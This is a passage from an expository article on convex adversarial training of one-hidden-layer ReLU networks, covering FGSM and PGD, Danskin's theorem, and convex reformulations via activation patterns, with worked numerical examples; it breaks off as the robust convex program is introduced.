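# Convex adversarial training of one-hidden-layer neural networks

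## The adversarial training problem and the usual way of solving it

Adversarial training fits a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not change its answers. Ordinary training picks the network's weights to make the average error on a set of labelled examples small, whereas adversarial training uses the error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit. Researchers took up the problem around 2014, when they found that very accurate image classifiers fail on images with tiny alterations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, by a quarter of its range. People could still read the digits easily, but a good neural network got 89.4% of them wrong.

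The usual way to train against such attacks is to nest one gradient search inside another, but neither search is guaranteed to find the best answer. For networks with a single hidden layer, one can instead replace the whole problem with a convex program, a type of optimisation problem in which a solver can find the best solution and prove that it has done so.

### The network and the objective

Take $n$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, with labels $y_k$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A one-hidden-layer network with ReLU activations computes

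$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,(u_j\cdot x)_+ ,\qquad (z)_+=\max(0,z).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, using its own weight vector $u_j$, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then combines these outputs, using the weights $\alpha_j$, into one number whose sign is the predicted label. To include constant offsets in the units, one can add to every input a coordinate that is fixed at one and that the attacker may not change.

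The product $y f(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and grows as $f(x)$ moves further to the correct side of zero. The hinge loss $(1-yf(x))_+$ is zero when the margin is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. Training also adds weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights with a user-chosen strength $\beta$.

Now the attacker. The perturbation set is the collection of changes $\delta$ the attacker may add to an input, most often all those with max norm at most $\epsilon$, so that no single coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker knows the network completely. The robust loss is the loss at the worst point of this set, and adversarial training solves

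$$\min_{u,\alpha}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\bigl(1-y_k f(x_k+\delta_k)\bigr)_+\;+\;\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\bigr).$$

*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) uses this form as the starting point for its convex programs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the general min-max version, for any network and loss, standard. It traces such formulations back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

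If the robust hinge loss at a training input is below 1, the margin is positive everywhere in that input's perturbation set, and no permitted attack on it can succeed. This guarantee applies only to the training inputs and the chosen $\epsilon$. It also depends on knowing the true inner maximum. An attack that misses the worst point gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, which can make the network look more robust than it is.

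### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as if it were linear in the input. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the slope in each coordinate. Then push every coordinate as far as the limit allows in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x)\bigr).$$

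For a linear function under a max-norm limit this is the best possible attack. It costs one pass of back-propagation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. From the current point $x^t$ it moves by a step size $\gamma$ along the sign of the gradient, then projects back into the perturbation set:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x^t+\gamma\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\bigr).$$

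Under the max norm, the projection $\Pi$ clips any coordinate more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to a distance of $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the set, while Bai and colleagues start from the clean input.

The hinge loss is flat where the margin exceeds 1, so its gradient there is zero and neither attack changes the input, even if an allowed perturbation would cause a misclassification. An attacker can avoid this by maximizing $-yf(x)$ instead of the loss.

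A harder problem remains. Consider a network with one real input and three hidden units, one of which reads only the constant coordinate:

$$f(x)=1-(x)_+-3\,(-x)_+ .$$

Let the input be $x=0.1$ with label $+1$, and let $\epsilon=0.5$. The clean margin is 0.9. Near this input, the loss rises with $x$, so FGSM moves to $0.6$, where the margin is 0.4 and the answer is still right. PGD from the clean input reaches the same point in smaller steps. But the attacker could also choose $x=-0.4$, where the margin is $-0.2$ and the answer is wrong. The true robust loss is therefore 1.2, while both attacks give 0.6. A random start helps because it falls below zero, where the search can reach the worst point, four times in ten. Ten restarts would all miss only about six times in a thousand, and in one dimension they take little computation. With hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows in advance how small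 the region of successful starting points is.

### The training loop

Gradient-based adversarial training puts the attack inside ordinary training. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each one, pick a random starting point in its perturbation set and run a fixed number of PGD steps against the current weights.
3. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
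4. Move the weights a short way against this gradient, and go back to step 1.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon=0.3$, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of size 2 with $\epsilon=8$, on pixels that run from 0 to 255. Each attack step requires computing a gradient, so their CIFAR-10 training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a method that needs less computation and gives equal weight to the clean loss and the loss at an FGSM point. It cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

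The choice of attack matters in both training and evaluation. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network only on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. The network had learned to fit the narrow set of points that FGSM produces. The same architecture trained with PGD scored 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, so the 7-step search had missed some successful perturbations.

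Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the final points were far apart. This is fairly good evidence that other gradient attacks will not do much better. As the paper concedes, it is much weaker evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case, because a rare peak that gradient searches do not reach would not show up in these losses.

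### Does the weight update lower the robust loss?

Step 3 of the loop does not account for the attacker's response to the new weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined as maxima. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one perturbation is worst, the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation, so the attacker's response makes no difference to first order.

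If several perturbations are equally bad, the slope of the robust loss in a given direction is the largest of the slopes at all of them. The gradient at just one of them therefore need not give a descent direction, although Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that it does. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at one of the tied points raises the robust loss however small the learning rate. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of the loss at them, with respect to two weights, are $(1,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. A step of $-t(1,1)$ lowers the loss at the first point by $2t$ and raises it at the second by $t$, so the maximum goes up by $t$. A step of $-t(0,1)$ would have lowered both.

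The theorem also assumes that the inner search succeeds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) includes a case where the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is zero, so training cannot proceed. This can easily happen with the hinge loss. If the attack finds only points with margin above 1, the example contributes nothing to the update, regardless of its true robust loss.

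The method works in practice despite these problems. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples fall steadily throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) grants that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but reports good robustness in practice against the type of perturbation used in training. Latorre and colleagues found that plain PGD training still beat their corrected method on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs), and they say current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard loop is therefore empirical, and there is no way to tell at the end of a run how far the result is from the best one.

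### What convexity would guarantee

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two points on it. A convex program minimises a convex function over a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In such a problem every local minimum is a global one. If a permitted point $b$ has a lower value than a permitted point $a$, the chord from $a$ to $b$ slopes downwards. The function never rises above that chord, so the segment contains lower points right next to $a$, and $a$ is not a local minimum.

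Solvers for convex programs can usually compute a lower bound on the optimum as they run. When the bound equals the value of the current solution, that solution is provably optimal. This guarantee applies only to the program as written, so the optimum can still do badly on new data. A convex program can also be far too large to solve.

The training objective is not convex in the network's weights, as an example with two training points shows. Let the inputs be $1$ and $-1$, both with label $+1$ and no adversarial perturbation. A network with hidden weights $u=(1,-1)$ and output weights $\alpha=(1,1)$ computes $|x|$ and has zero hinge loss. Swapping its two hidden units gives a second network that computes the same function. Halfway between these two networks, both hidden weights are zero, so the output is zero everywhere and the hinge loss is 1. Weight decay is $2\beta$ at both endpoints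 and $\beta$ at the midpoint, so when $\beta<1$ the objective is higher at the midpoint than at the endpoints, which a convex function does not allow.

Gradient descent on a landscape like this is generally guaranteed to find a local minimum at best, though stronger results exist for very wide networks. This makes failures hard to diagnose in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting one class for every input, while the same networks learned accurate classifiers from clean data. They attributed the collapse to a lack of capacity, which may well be right, but a failed gradient run can't show whether no good robust network of that size exists or the search missed it. Finding a global optimum would distinguish between the two.

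The inner problem is difficult for a reason unrelated to the weights. Reliable maximisation calls for a concave function, which is a convex function turned upside down. In the three-unit example, the attacker's objective has two peaks with a valley between them, which is why PGD got stuck. So the outer problem is non-convex in the weights and the inner problem is non-concave in the perturbation, and fixing one does not fix the other.

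### Without a hidden layer

Remove the hidden layer and both difficulties vanish. A linear classifier computes $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and a perturbation changes its output by $w\cdot\delta$. The largest such change over all $\delta$ of norm at most 1 is by definition the dual norm of $w$:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le1} w\cdot\delta .$$

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore lower the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, whatever the input. Since the hinge loss only grows as the margin falls, the worst margin gives the worst loss, and

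$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\bigl(1-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\bigr)_+=\bigl(1-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)_+ .$$

For the max norm, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, $\|w\|_1$, because the attacker moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight.

Take $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,1)$, $y=+1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The clean margin is $2-1=1$, so the hinge loss is 0. The dual norm is $2+1=3$, and the margin falls to $1-0.3=0.7$. Direct calculation agrees: the worst input is $(0.9,\,1.1)$, and $1.8-1.1=0.7$. The hinge loss has risen from 0 to 0.3. Other limits on the attacker give other dual norms and less damage:

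| Norm that limits the attacker | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst perturbation | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | sum of absolute values, 3 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean norm | Euclidean norm, 2.24 | (−0.089, 0.045) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Sum of absolute values | max norm, 2 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The inner maximum now has a formula that is convex in $w$, because a linear term plus a norm is convex and taking the positive part preserves convexity. Adding weight decay also preserves it. A solver can therefore find the global optimum of adversarial training for a linear classifier without PGD or a nested loop.

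Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same expression for logistic regression, where FGSM is exact. They noted that adversarial training puts $\|w\|_1$ inside the loss, so an example's contribution to the penalty disappears once its margin is large enough, whereas an ordinary $\|w\|_1$ penalty is added outside the loss and applies whatever the margins are.

Whether the norm appears inside each point's loss or as a separate penalty depends on whether the attacker has a budget for each point or one budget for all of them. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with hinge loss plus a norm penalty, is equivalent to a robust problem without a penalty. In their robust problem, which *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) sets out in formulas, the attacker divides one budget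 $\lambda$ among all the training points. The attacker does best by using the whole budget on a point that already incurs a loss, which raises the total loss by $\lambda$ times the norm of $w$. If no linear classifier separates the data, such a point always exists, and the norm becomes a separate term added to the loss. In adversarial training, each point has its own budget $\epsilon$, so the norm stays inside each point's loss.

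Linear regression shows the same pattern. An attacker can push each prediction $x_i\cdot w$ away from its target by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ in whichever direction the error already points, so the worst squared error is

$$\bigl(|x_i\cdot w-y_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, start from this formula and let the budget vary from point to point, subject to a joint limit on all the budgets. The resulting family of problems ranges from adversarial training, where every point has the same fixed budget, to a problem that limits the average squared budget. Under a max-norm attacker, the latter becomes the square-root Lasso, an established method for regression with many irrelevant inputs. For the whole family, they prove error bounds that shrink as the amount of data grows,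 and they show that one can set the budget without knowing how noisy the data are. Adversarial training of linear models is thus well understood, and much of it is related to regularisation methods that statisticians were already using.

### Why a hidden layer breaks the formula

The dual-norm formula requires the network to have the same slope over the whole perturbation set. Near an input $x$, a ReLU network is linear, with slope equal to the sum of $\alpha_j u_j$ over the active hidden units, so the formula holds if no unit switches on or off within the perturbation set. Otherwise it can be badly off. In the three-unit example, the slope at $x=0.1$ is $-1$, so the formula predicts a worst margin of $0.9-0.5=0.4$. The true worst margin is $-0.2$, because one unit switches off and a steeper one switches on as the input crosses zero.

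Treating each unit separately gives a valid but far too pessimistic bound. The output of unit $j$ can change by at most $\epsilon\|u_j\|_*$, so the total can change by at most the sum of these amounts weighted by $|\alpha_j|$. In the example, this guarantees only that the worst margin is at least $0.9-0.5\,(1+3)=-1.1$. The bound is too pessimistic because it adds up the worst change for each unit, even when the attacker would have to move the input up for one unit and down for another at the same time.

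The attacker wants to maximise $-yf(x+\delta)$, which is a sum of terms $-y\alpha_j\,(u_j\cdot(x+\delta))_+$. Each ReLU is convex in $\delta$, so a term is concave when $y\alpha_j$ is positive and convex when it is negative. The convex terms can create separate local maxima. A network that can output both labels needs output weights of both signs, so some terms will be convex for at least one label. One could still find the exact maximum by solving a linear problem for each combination of active and inactive units, but with $m$ units there can be up to $2^m$ combinations.

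Units can switch on or off even when $\epsilon$ is small. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable precisely because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing the exact linear pieces along the line from an input to its FGSM example. The two ends typically lay on different pieces, and the line crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction did. Switching seems to be most common in attack directions, so to recover the closed form, a method has to control which units are active across the whole perturbation set. Once that pattern is fixed, the output is again linear in the input and the worst perturbation follows from a dual norm.

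## How ordinary training of a ReLU network becomes a convex problem

If we fix which training points activate a hidden unit, its output is linear in both its weights and its input. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, used this to turn ordinary training, without an attacker, into a convex program with the same optimal value.

Stack the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, so that the vector $Xu$ lists a hidden unit's weighted sums on all the training points at once. Ordinary training solves

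$$\min_{u,\alpha}\;\ell\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Xu_j)_+\alpha_j,\;y\Bigr)+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is a convex loss. Pilanci and Ergen proved their theorem for squared loss and extended it to every convex loss, including the hinge loss. Two things stop this objective from being convex: the kink in the ReLU, and the product of hidden weights and output weights. Activation patterns deal with the kink, and a rescaling deals with the product.

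### Activation patterns

Record where a unit with weights $u$ is active in a diagonal matrix $D$, with a one in position $k$ if $x_k\cdot u\ge 0$ and a zero otherwise. Multiplying by $D$ keeps the entries of $Xu$ at the active points and erases the rest, so

$$(Xu)_+=DXu .$$

With $D$ fixed, the right-hand side is linear in $u$. It equals the unit's true output only if $u$ really produces the pattern $D$. The matrix $2D-I$ has $+1$ for each active point and $-1$ for each inactive one, so the requirement is

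$$(2D-I)Xu\ge 0 ,$$

which is one linear inequality per training point. The vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a cone: adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another.

Take three inputs on a line, $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and append the constant coordinate to each, which gives the rows $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A unit with weights $(a,b)$ then outputs $(ax+b)_+$. Because $ax+b$ changes sign at most once along the line, a unit that is active on some of the points but not all must be active at one end and inactive at the other. That leaves six patterns:

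| Active on | Condition on $a$ and $b$ | Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| no point | $b\le -\lvert a\rvert$ | $0,\;0,\;0$ |
| 1 | $-a\le b\le 0$ | $0,\;0,\;a+b$ |
| 0 and 1 | $0\le b\le a$ | $0,\;b,\;a+b$ |
| all three | $b\ge \lvert a\rvert$ | $b-a,\;b,\;a+b$ |
| −1 and 0 | $0\le b\le -a$ | $b-a,\;b,\;0$ |
| −1 | $a\le b\le 0$ | $b-a,\;0,\;0$ |

Units can produce only six of the eight possible lists of three zeros and ones. No unit is active on the middle point alone, or on both end points but not the middle one.

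Without the conditions in the table, the linear expression $DXu$ could differ from the output of the ReLU unit. For example, the pattern "active on 0 and 1" with the vector $(2,-1)$ would give the outputs $0,-1,1$, but no ReLU unit outputs $-1$, and the actual unit gives $0,0,1$. The condition $b\ge0$ rules this vector out.

### From squared weights to unsquared norms

Multiply a unit's hidden weights by a positive number $c$ and divide its output weight by $c$. The function stays the same, because $(cz)_+=c\,(z)_+$, but the weight decay changes. For any $u$ and $\alpha$,

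$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|u\|_2^2+\alpha^2\bigr)\;\ge\;\|u\|_2\,|\alpha| ,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $\|u\|_2=|\alpha|$. A unit with $\|u\|_2=5$ and $\alpha=0.2$ has a left-hand side of 12.52. Rescaled so that both equal 1, it computes the same function and the left-hand side is 1. An optimal network therefore has every unit balanced in this way, and one can write the penalty on a unit as $\beta\|u\|_2|\alpha|$.

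Setting $v=|\alpha|u$ replaces the product of the unit's weights with one vector and the sign of its output weight. The unit contributes $(Xv)_+$ to the predictions if that sign is positive and $-(Xv)_+$ if it is negative, and its penalty is $\beta\|v\|_2$.

The new norm is not squared, so the penalty behaves differently near zero. A squared norm is flat there, so a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. The unsquared penalty rises at rate $\beta$ in every direction from zero, so $v$ becomes nonzero only if that lowers the loss by more than $\beta$ per unit of length. Because all the coordinates of $v$ share one norm, the penalty sets whole units to zero rather than individual weights. Statisticians call this a group Lasso penalty. Weight decay in a ReLU network therefore also selects units, although this is hard to see when it is written in the usual way.

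### The standard convex program

Two units with the same pattern $D$ and the same sign of output weight can merge into one. Their joint contribution is $DXv_1+DXv_2=DX(v_1+v_2)$, the sum $v_1+v_2$ satisfies the same inequalities, and its norm is at most $\|v_1\|_2+\|v_2\|_2$. One vector per pattern and sign is therefore enough. Number the patterns $D_1,\dots,D_P$, and write $v_i$ for the unit with pattern $D_i$ and a positive output weight and $w_i$ for the one with a negative output weight. The standard convex program is

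$$\min_{v,w}\;\ell\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i),\;y\Bigr)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\bigl(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0,\quad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The predictions are linear in the variables, the loss and the norms are convex, and the constraints are linear inequalities, so the program is convex. The program also removes the symmetry in the earlier two-point example. Each variable belongs to a particular pattern, so the variables have no order to swap, and both networks in that example correspond to the same point.

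To get a network back from a solution, create one hidden unit for every non-zero vector:

$$u=\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}},\;\;\alpha=\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}},\;\;\alpha=-\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}.$$

Each unit is balanced, so its weight decay is $\beta\|v_i\|_2$ or $\beta\|w_i\|_2$. The network makes the same predictions on the training points as the program's solution and has the same objective value.

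The $w_i$ units need a negative output weight, but *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) prints the recovery formula with a positive output weight in both cases. Coding the formula as printed will produce a different network from the one the convex program found. The penalty factor is also misprinted. A factor of $\beta/2$ on the squared weights becomes $\beta$ on the norms, but the same paper prints $\beta/2$ in both places, and the survey *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* (Zeger and Pilanci) prints $\beta$ in both. This error only changes the effective strength of the regularisation.

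### Three points solved by hand

Give the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ the labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, which no linear classifier can fit, and use the average hinge loss with $\beta\le 1/9$. With $P=6$ and $d=2$ the program has 24 variables and 36 inequalities, but the answer needs just three non-zero vectors:

- $v=(2,0)$, with the pattern "active on 0 and 1"
- $v=(-2,0)$, with the pattern "active on −1 and 0"
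- $w=(0,1)$, with the pattern "active on all three".

Together they compute $f(x)=2|x|-1$. All three margins are 1, so the hinge loss is zero and the objective equals the penalty, $\beta(2+2+1)=5\beta$. The recovered hidden weights are $(\sqrt2,0)$, $(-\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the output weights are $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt2$ and $-1$. With the sign error, the last output weight would be $+1$ and the network would compute $2|x|+1$, which misclassifies the middle point.

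Can any other network do better than $5\beta$? To show that none can, attach a multiplier $\mu_k$ to each training point, here $\mu=(\beta,3\beta,\beta)$. The hinge loss $(1-yf)_+$ is at least $t(1-yf)$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Since $\beta\le1/9$, no multiplier exceeds $1/3$, and the average loss of any network is at least $\sum_k\mu_k(1-y_kf(x_k))$. Its whole objective is therefore at least

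$$\sum_k\mu_k\;-\;\Bigl[\sum_k\mu_k\,y_kf(x_k)-\beta\sum_j\|v_j\|_2\Bigr],$$

where $v_j$ is the combined weight vector of unit $j$. The first sum is $5\beta$. The bracket cannot be positive if every possible unit, scaled to length one, satisfies

$$\Bigl|\sum_k\mu_k\,y_k\,(x_k\cdot u)_+\Bigr|\le\beta .$$

These infinitely many units all fall under the six patterns. In table order, the sum divided by $\beta$ is $0$, $a+b$, $a-2b$, $-b$, $-a-2b$ and $b-a$. With $a^2+b^2=1$ and the condition in each row, all six expressions stay between $-1$ and $1$, so no network of any width gets below $5\beta$. The sum reaches $\pm\beta$ only for the directions $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are those of the three units in the solution.

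### The duality argument in general

Pilanci and Ergen's proof follows the same route for arbitrary data. In outline:

1. Rescale the hidden weights to length at most one, so that the penalty becomes $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|$. For fixed hidden weights, finding the best output weights is a convex problem. Its dual, the associated problem of finding the best lower bound, has one multiplier per training point and one constraint per hidden unit.
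2. Swap the minimum over hidden weights with the maximum over multipliers. The swap can only lower the value, and the constraint now has to hold for every possible hidden unit.
3. Split these infinitely many constraints by activation pattern. For one pattern, the worst unit solves a linear maximisation over a convex set, and a second use of duality describes that condition with finitely many variables.
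4. Take the dual of the resulting finite problem. This gives the standard convex program, so its optimum is a lower bound on the training objective.
5. Recover a network from the solution. It attains the bound, so the two optimal values are equal.

*Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) later gave a proof that does not use duality. The survey by Zeger and Pilanci points out that merging units is one way to do this. Every network maps to a permitted point of the program whose objective is no higher than the network's, and every permitted point maps back to a network with the same objective.

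Any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints also give a lower bound on the optimum, so Pilanci and Ergen can bound how far a network trained by back-propagation is from the best possible. Checking the constraints is difficult because it again means going through the patterns.

### How wide the network must be

Steps 1 to 4 hold for a network of any width, but step 5 needs at least as many hidden units as the solution has non-zero vectors. The smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution is denoted $m^*$. If the network has fewer than $m^*$ units, the program's optimum is only a lower bound on the objective value the network can achieve.

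The network needs at most $n+1$ units. For any solution, let $T$ be the sum of the norms of its vectors. Dividing the list of $n$ predictions by $T$ gives a weighted average of the outputs of units of length one, some with their signs reversed. Each of these outputs is a point in $n$-dimensional space. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of points in $n$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $n+1$ of them. Keeping only those units, with the new weights, leaves the predictions and the total penalty unchanged. The three-point example needs three units, one fewer than the limit of four.

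A solver need not return the solution with the fewest units, since optimal solutions are often not unique. Although a small optimal network exists, Bai and colleagues point out that finding one with $n+1$ units or fewer still requires solving a convex program whose number of constraints can be exponential.

Width also matters for gradient training, which can get stuck in local minima when the network is narrow. Pilanci and Ergen fitted five points on a line, with labels $1,-1,1,1,-1$, squared loss and a bias, and compared the convex program with ten runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches. With 8 hidden units, SGD got stuck in local minima. More runs reached the optimum with 15 units, and still more with 50. In an earlier version of the paper, the full convex program reached a training objective of 0.0026 in 118 seconds on 50 points in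 two dimensions, while gradient descent ended at 0.0032 after 890 seconds. The times depend on how long gradient descent runs, so the difference in objective is the better evidence. On an artificial classification problem that a small network can fit perfectly, Mishkin and colleagues found that four of ten SGD runs settled at suboptimal points, while the convex solver reached perfect accuracy every time.

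### The number of patterns and the cost of solving

Each training point $x_k$ divides the space of weight vectors along the plane $x_k\cdot u=0$, and each region between these planes is the cone of one pattern. Moving $u$ in a direction perpendicular to all the inputs does not change $Xu$, so only $r$ dimensions matter, where $r$ is the rank of $X$, the number of linearly independent inputs.

Let $P(n,r)$ be the largest possible number of regions. When one adds the $n$-th plane, the other $n-1$ planes cut it into at most $P(n-1,r-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. So $P(n,r)=P(n-1,r)+P(n-1,r-1)$, which leads to the bound

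$$P\;\le\;2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\;\le\;2r\Bigl(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Bigr)^{r}.$$

The first inequality is an equality when the inputs are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. For the three points, $n=3$ and $r=2$, so the sum gives $2(1+2)=6$, as in the table. The second bound gives about 30, more than the eight possible lists, so it is useful only for seeing how $P$ grows. Alignment lowers the number of patterns. In an example from Zeger and Pilanci, the points $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(1,0)$ have only four, because the first two lie in the same direction from the origin and every unit is active on both or on neither.

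A few extra patterns can arise when a point lies exactly on a unit's boundary. They are harmless because each one's cone lies inside the cone of an ordinary pattern, as Mishkin and colleagues showed.

For points on a line with a bias, the count is $2n$. The count grows fast with the rank. For example, 100 points of rank 10 in general position have about 3.8 trillion patterns. If the inputs are linearly independent, as they can be when there are fewer images than pixels in each image, then $r=n$ and all $2^n$ patterns occur.

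The program has $2dP$ variables and $2nP$ linear inequalities. An interior-point method, the standard kind of solver for such problems, approaches the optimum from inside the permitted set and has to solve a large linear system at each step. Pilanci and Ergen put the total cost at no more than

$$O\Bigl(d^3r^3\Bigl(\frac{n}{r}\Bigr)^{3r}\Bigr).$$

For a fixed rank $r$, this bound is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent is $3r$. Doubling the number of training points multiplies the bound by $8^r$, which is 64 for rank 2 and about a billion for rank 10. Pilanci and Ergen suggest convolutional networks as a favourable case, because a small filter acts on only a few numbers at a time. However, a $3\times3$ filter has $r=9$, which makes the exponent 27, so the bound still grows very quickly with $n$.

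It is still a large improvement on the best earlier algorithm with a guarantee of global optimality, which searched through the linear pieces of all $m$ units at once. That algorithm took time of order $2^m n^{dm}$, which is exponential in the number of units as well as in the dimension. Pilanci and Ergen cite a proof that the exponential dependence on $d$ is unavoidable, even for two hidden units, unless P = NP. Zeger and Pilanci add that training without weight decay is NP-hard even for a fixed dimension, and that training can also become NP-hard when the network falls below a critical width. So the theorem's two conditions, weight decay and enough units, help make the problem tractable in low dimensions. In practice, solvers use a random sample of the patterns.

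### A formulation without patterns

Is the list of patterns itself avoidable? Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2025), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found an exact convex program that does without it. Their approach splits a unit's weighted sums into a positive part $p=(Xu)_+$ and a negative part $q$, so that $Xu=p-q$. Both parts are non-negative, and at each training point at least one of them is zero. Stack $p$, $q$, the hidden weights and the output weights of a unit into one long vector $\lambda$. The network's predictions and its weight decay depend only on products of pairs of entries in $\lambda$, so they are linear in the matrix

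$$\Lambda=\sum_j\lambda_j\lambda_j^{\top}.$$

The program optimises over $\Lambda$ directly. This matrix has $2n+d+c$ rows, where $c$ is the number of outputs, and its size does not depend on the number of hidden units or the number of patterns. For the three-point example it is a $9\times9$ matrix. The equivalence holds once the width passes a critical value, and Prakhya and colleagues prove that this value is at most $\max\{2n+d+c,\;2n^2+n-1\}$. For the three points this bound is 20 units, whereas Carathéodory's theorem gives four for a single output.

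However, this program requires the part of $\Lambda$ belonging to $p$ and $q$ to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices $zz^{\top}$ in which no $z$ has a negative entry. The set of such matrices is convex, but optimising over it is NP-hard in general, so the program is convex but still intractable. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (2020) gives an earlier program for networks with several outputs. That program uses a similar set for each activation pattern, so it requires both enumerating the patterns and optimising over these sets.

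Prakhya and colleagues instead solve a relaxation, a problem over a larger set, which requires only that $\Lambda$ have no negative eigenvalues and that the entries in the $p$ and $q$ part be non-negative. This is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time, but its optimum may lie below the true one. On two kinds of artificial data, with 25 and 60 training points, the relaxation's value was between 77% and 98% of the loss that SGD reached with 300 hidden units. The gap between the relaxation and the true optimum may be smaller, since SGD may have missed that optimum. Recovering a network from $\Lambda$ requires a further non-convex step, for which they use a heuristic without a convergence guarantee.

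Without biases and with the stronger of two regularisation settings, the networks obtained this way had higher test accuracy than SGD-trained networks on the three smallest of five real datasets and lower accuracy on the two largest. For 1,000 MNIST images reduced to 20 features, their accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 81.8% for SGD, and the solver ran for about 18 hours. The pattern-based program would need up to about $10^{40}$ patterns for the same data, so neither exact program can be solved even at this size.

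## Adding the attacker to the ReLU program

The standard convex program's formula for the network's output holds only while every hidden unit keeps its activation pattern, and a perturbation can break the pattern. Replacing only the program's loss with the worst loss over the perturbation set therefore gives wrong answers. To make the program robust, Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, also require each pattern to hold over the whole perturbation set. The problem stays convex, and the worst attack on each training point then has a closed form. To their knowledge, this was the first convex program for adversarial training.

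### Why a worst case in the objective is not enough

Let $\Delta$ be the matrix whose $k$-th row is the perturbation $\delta_k$ of training point $x_k$. The naive robust program would be

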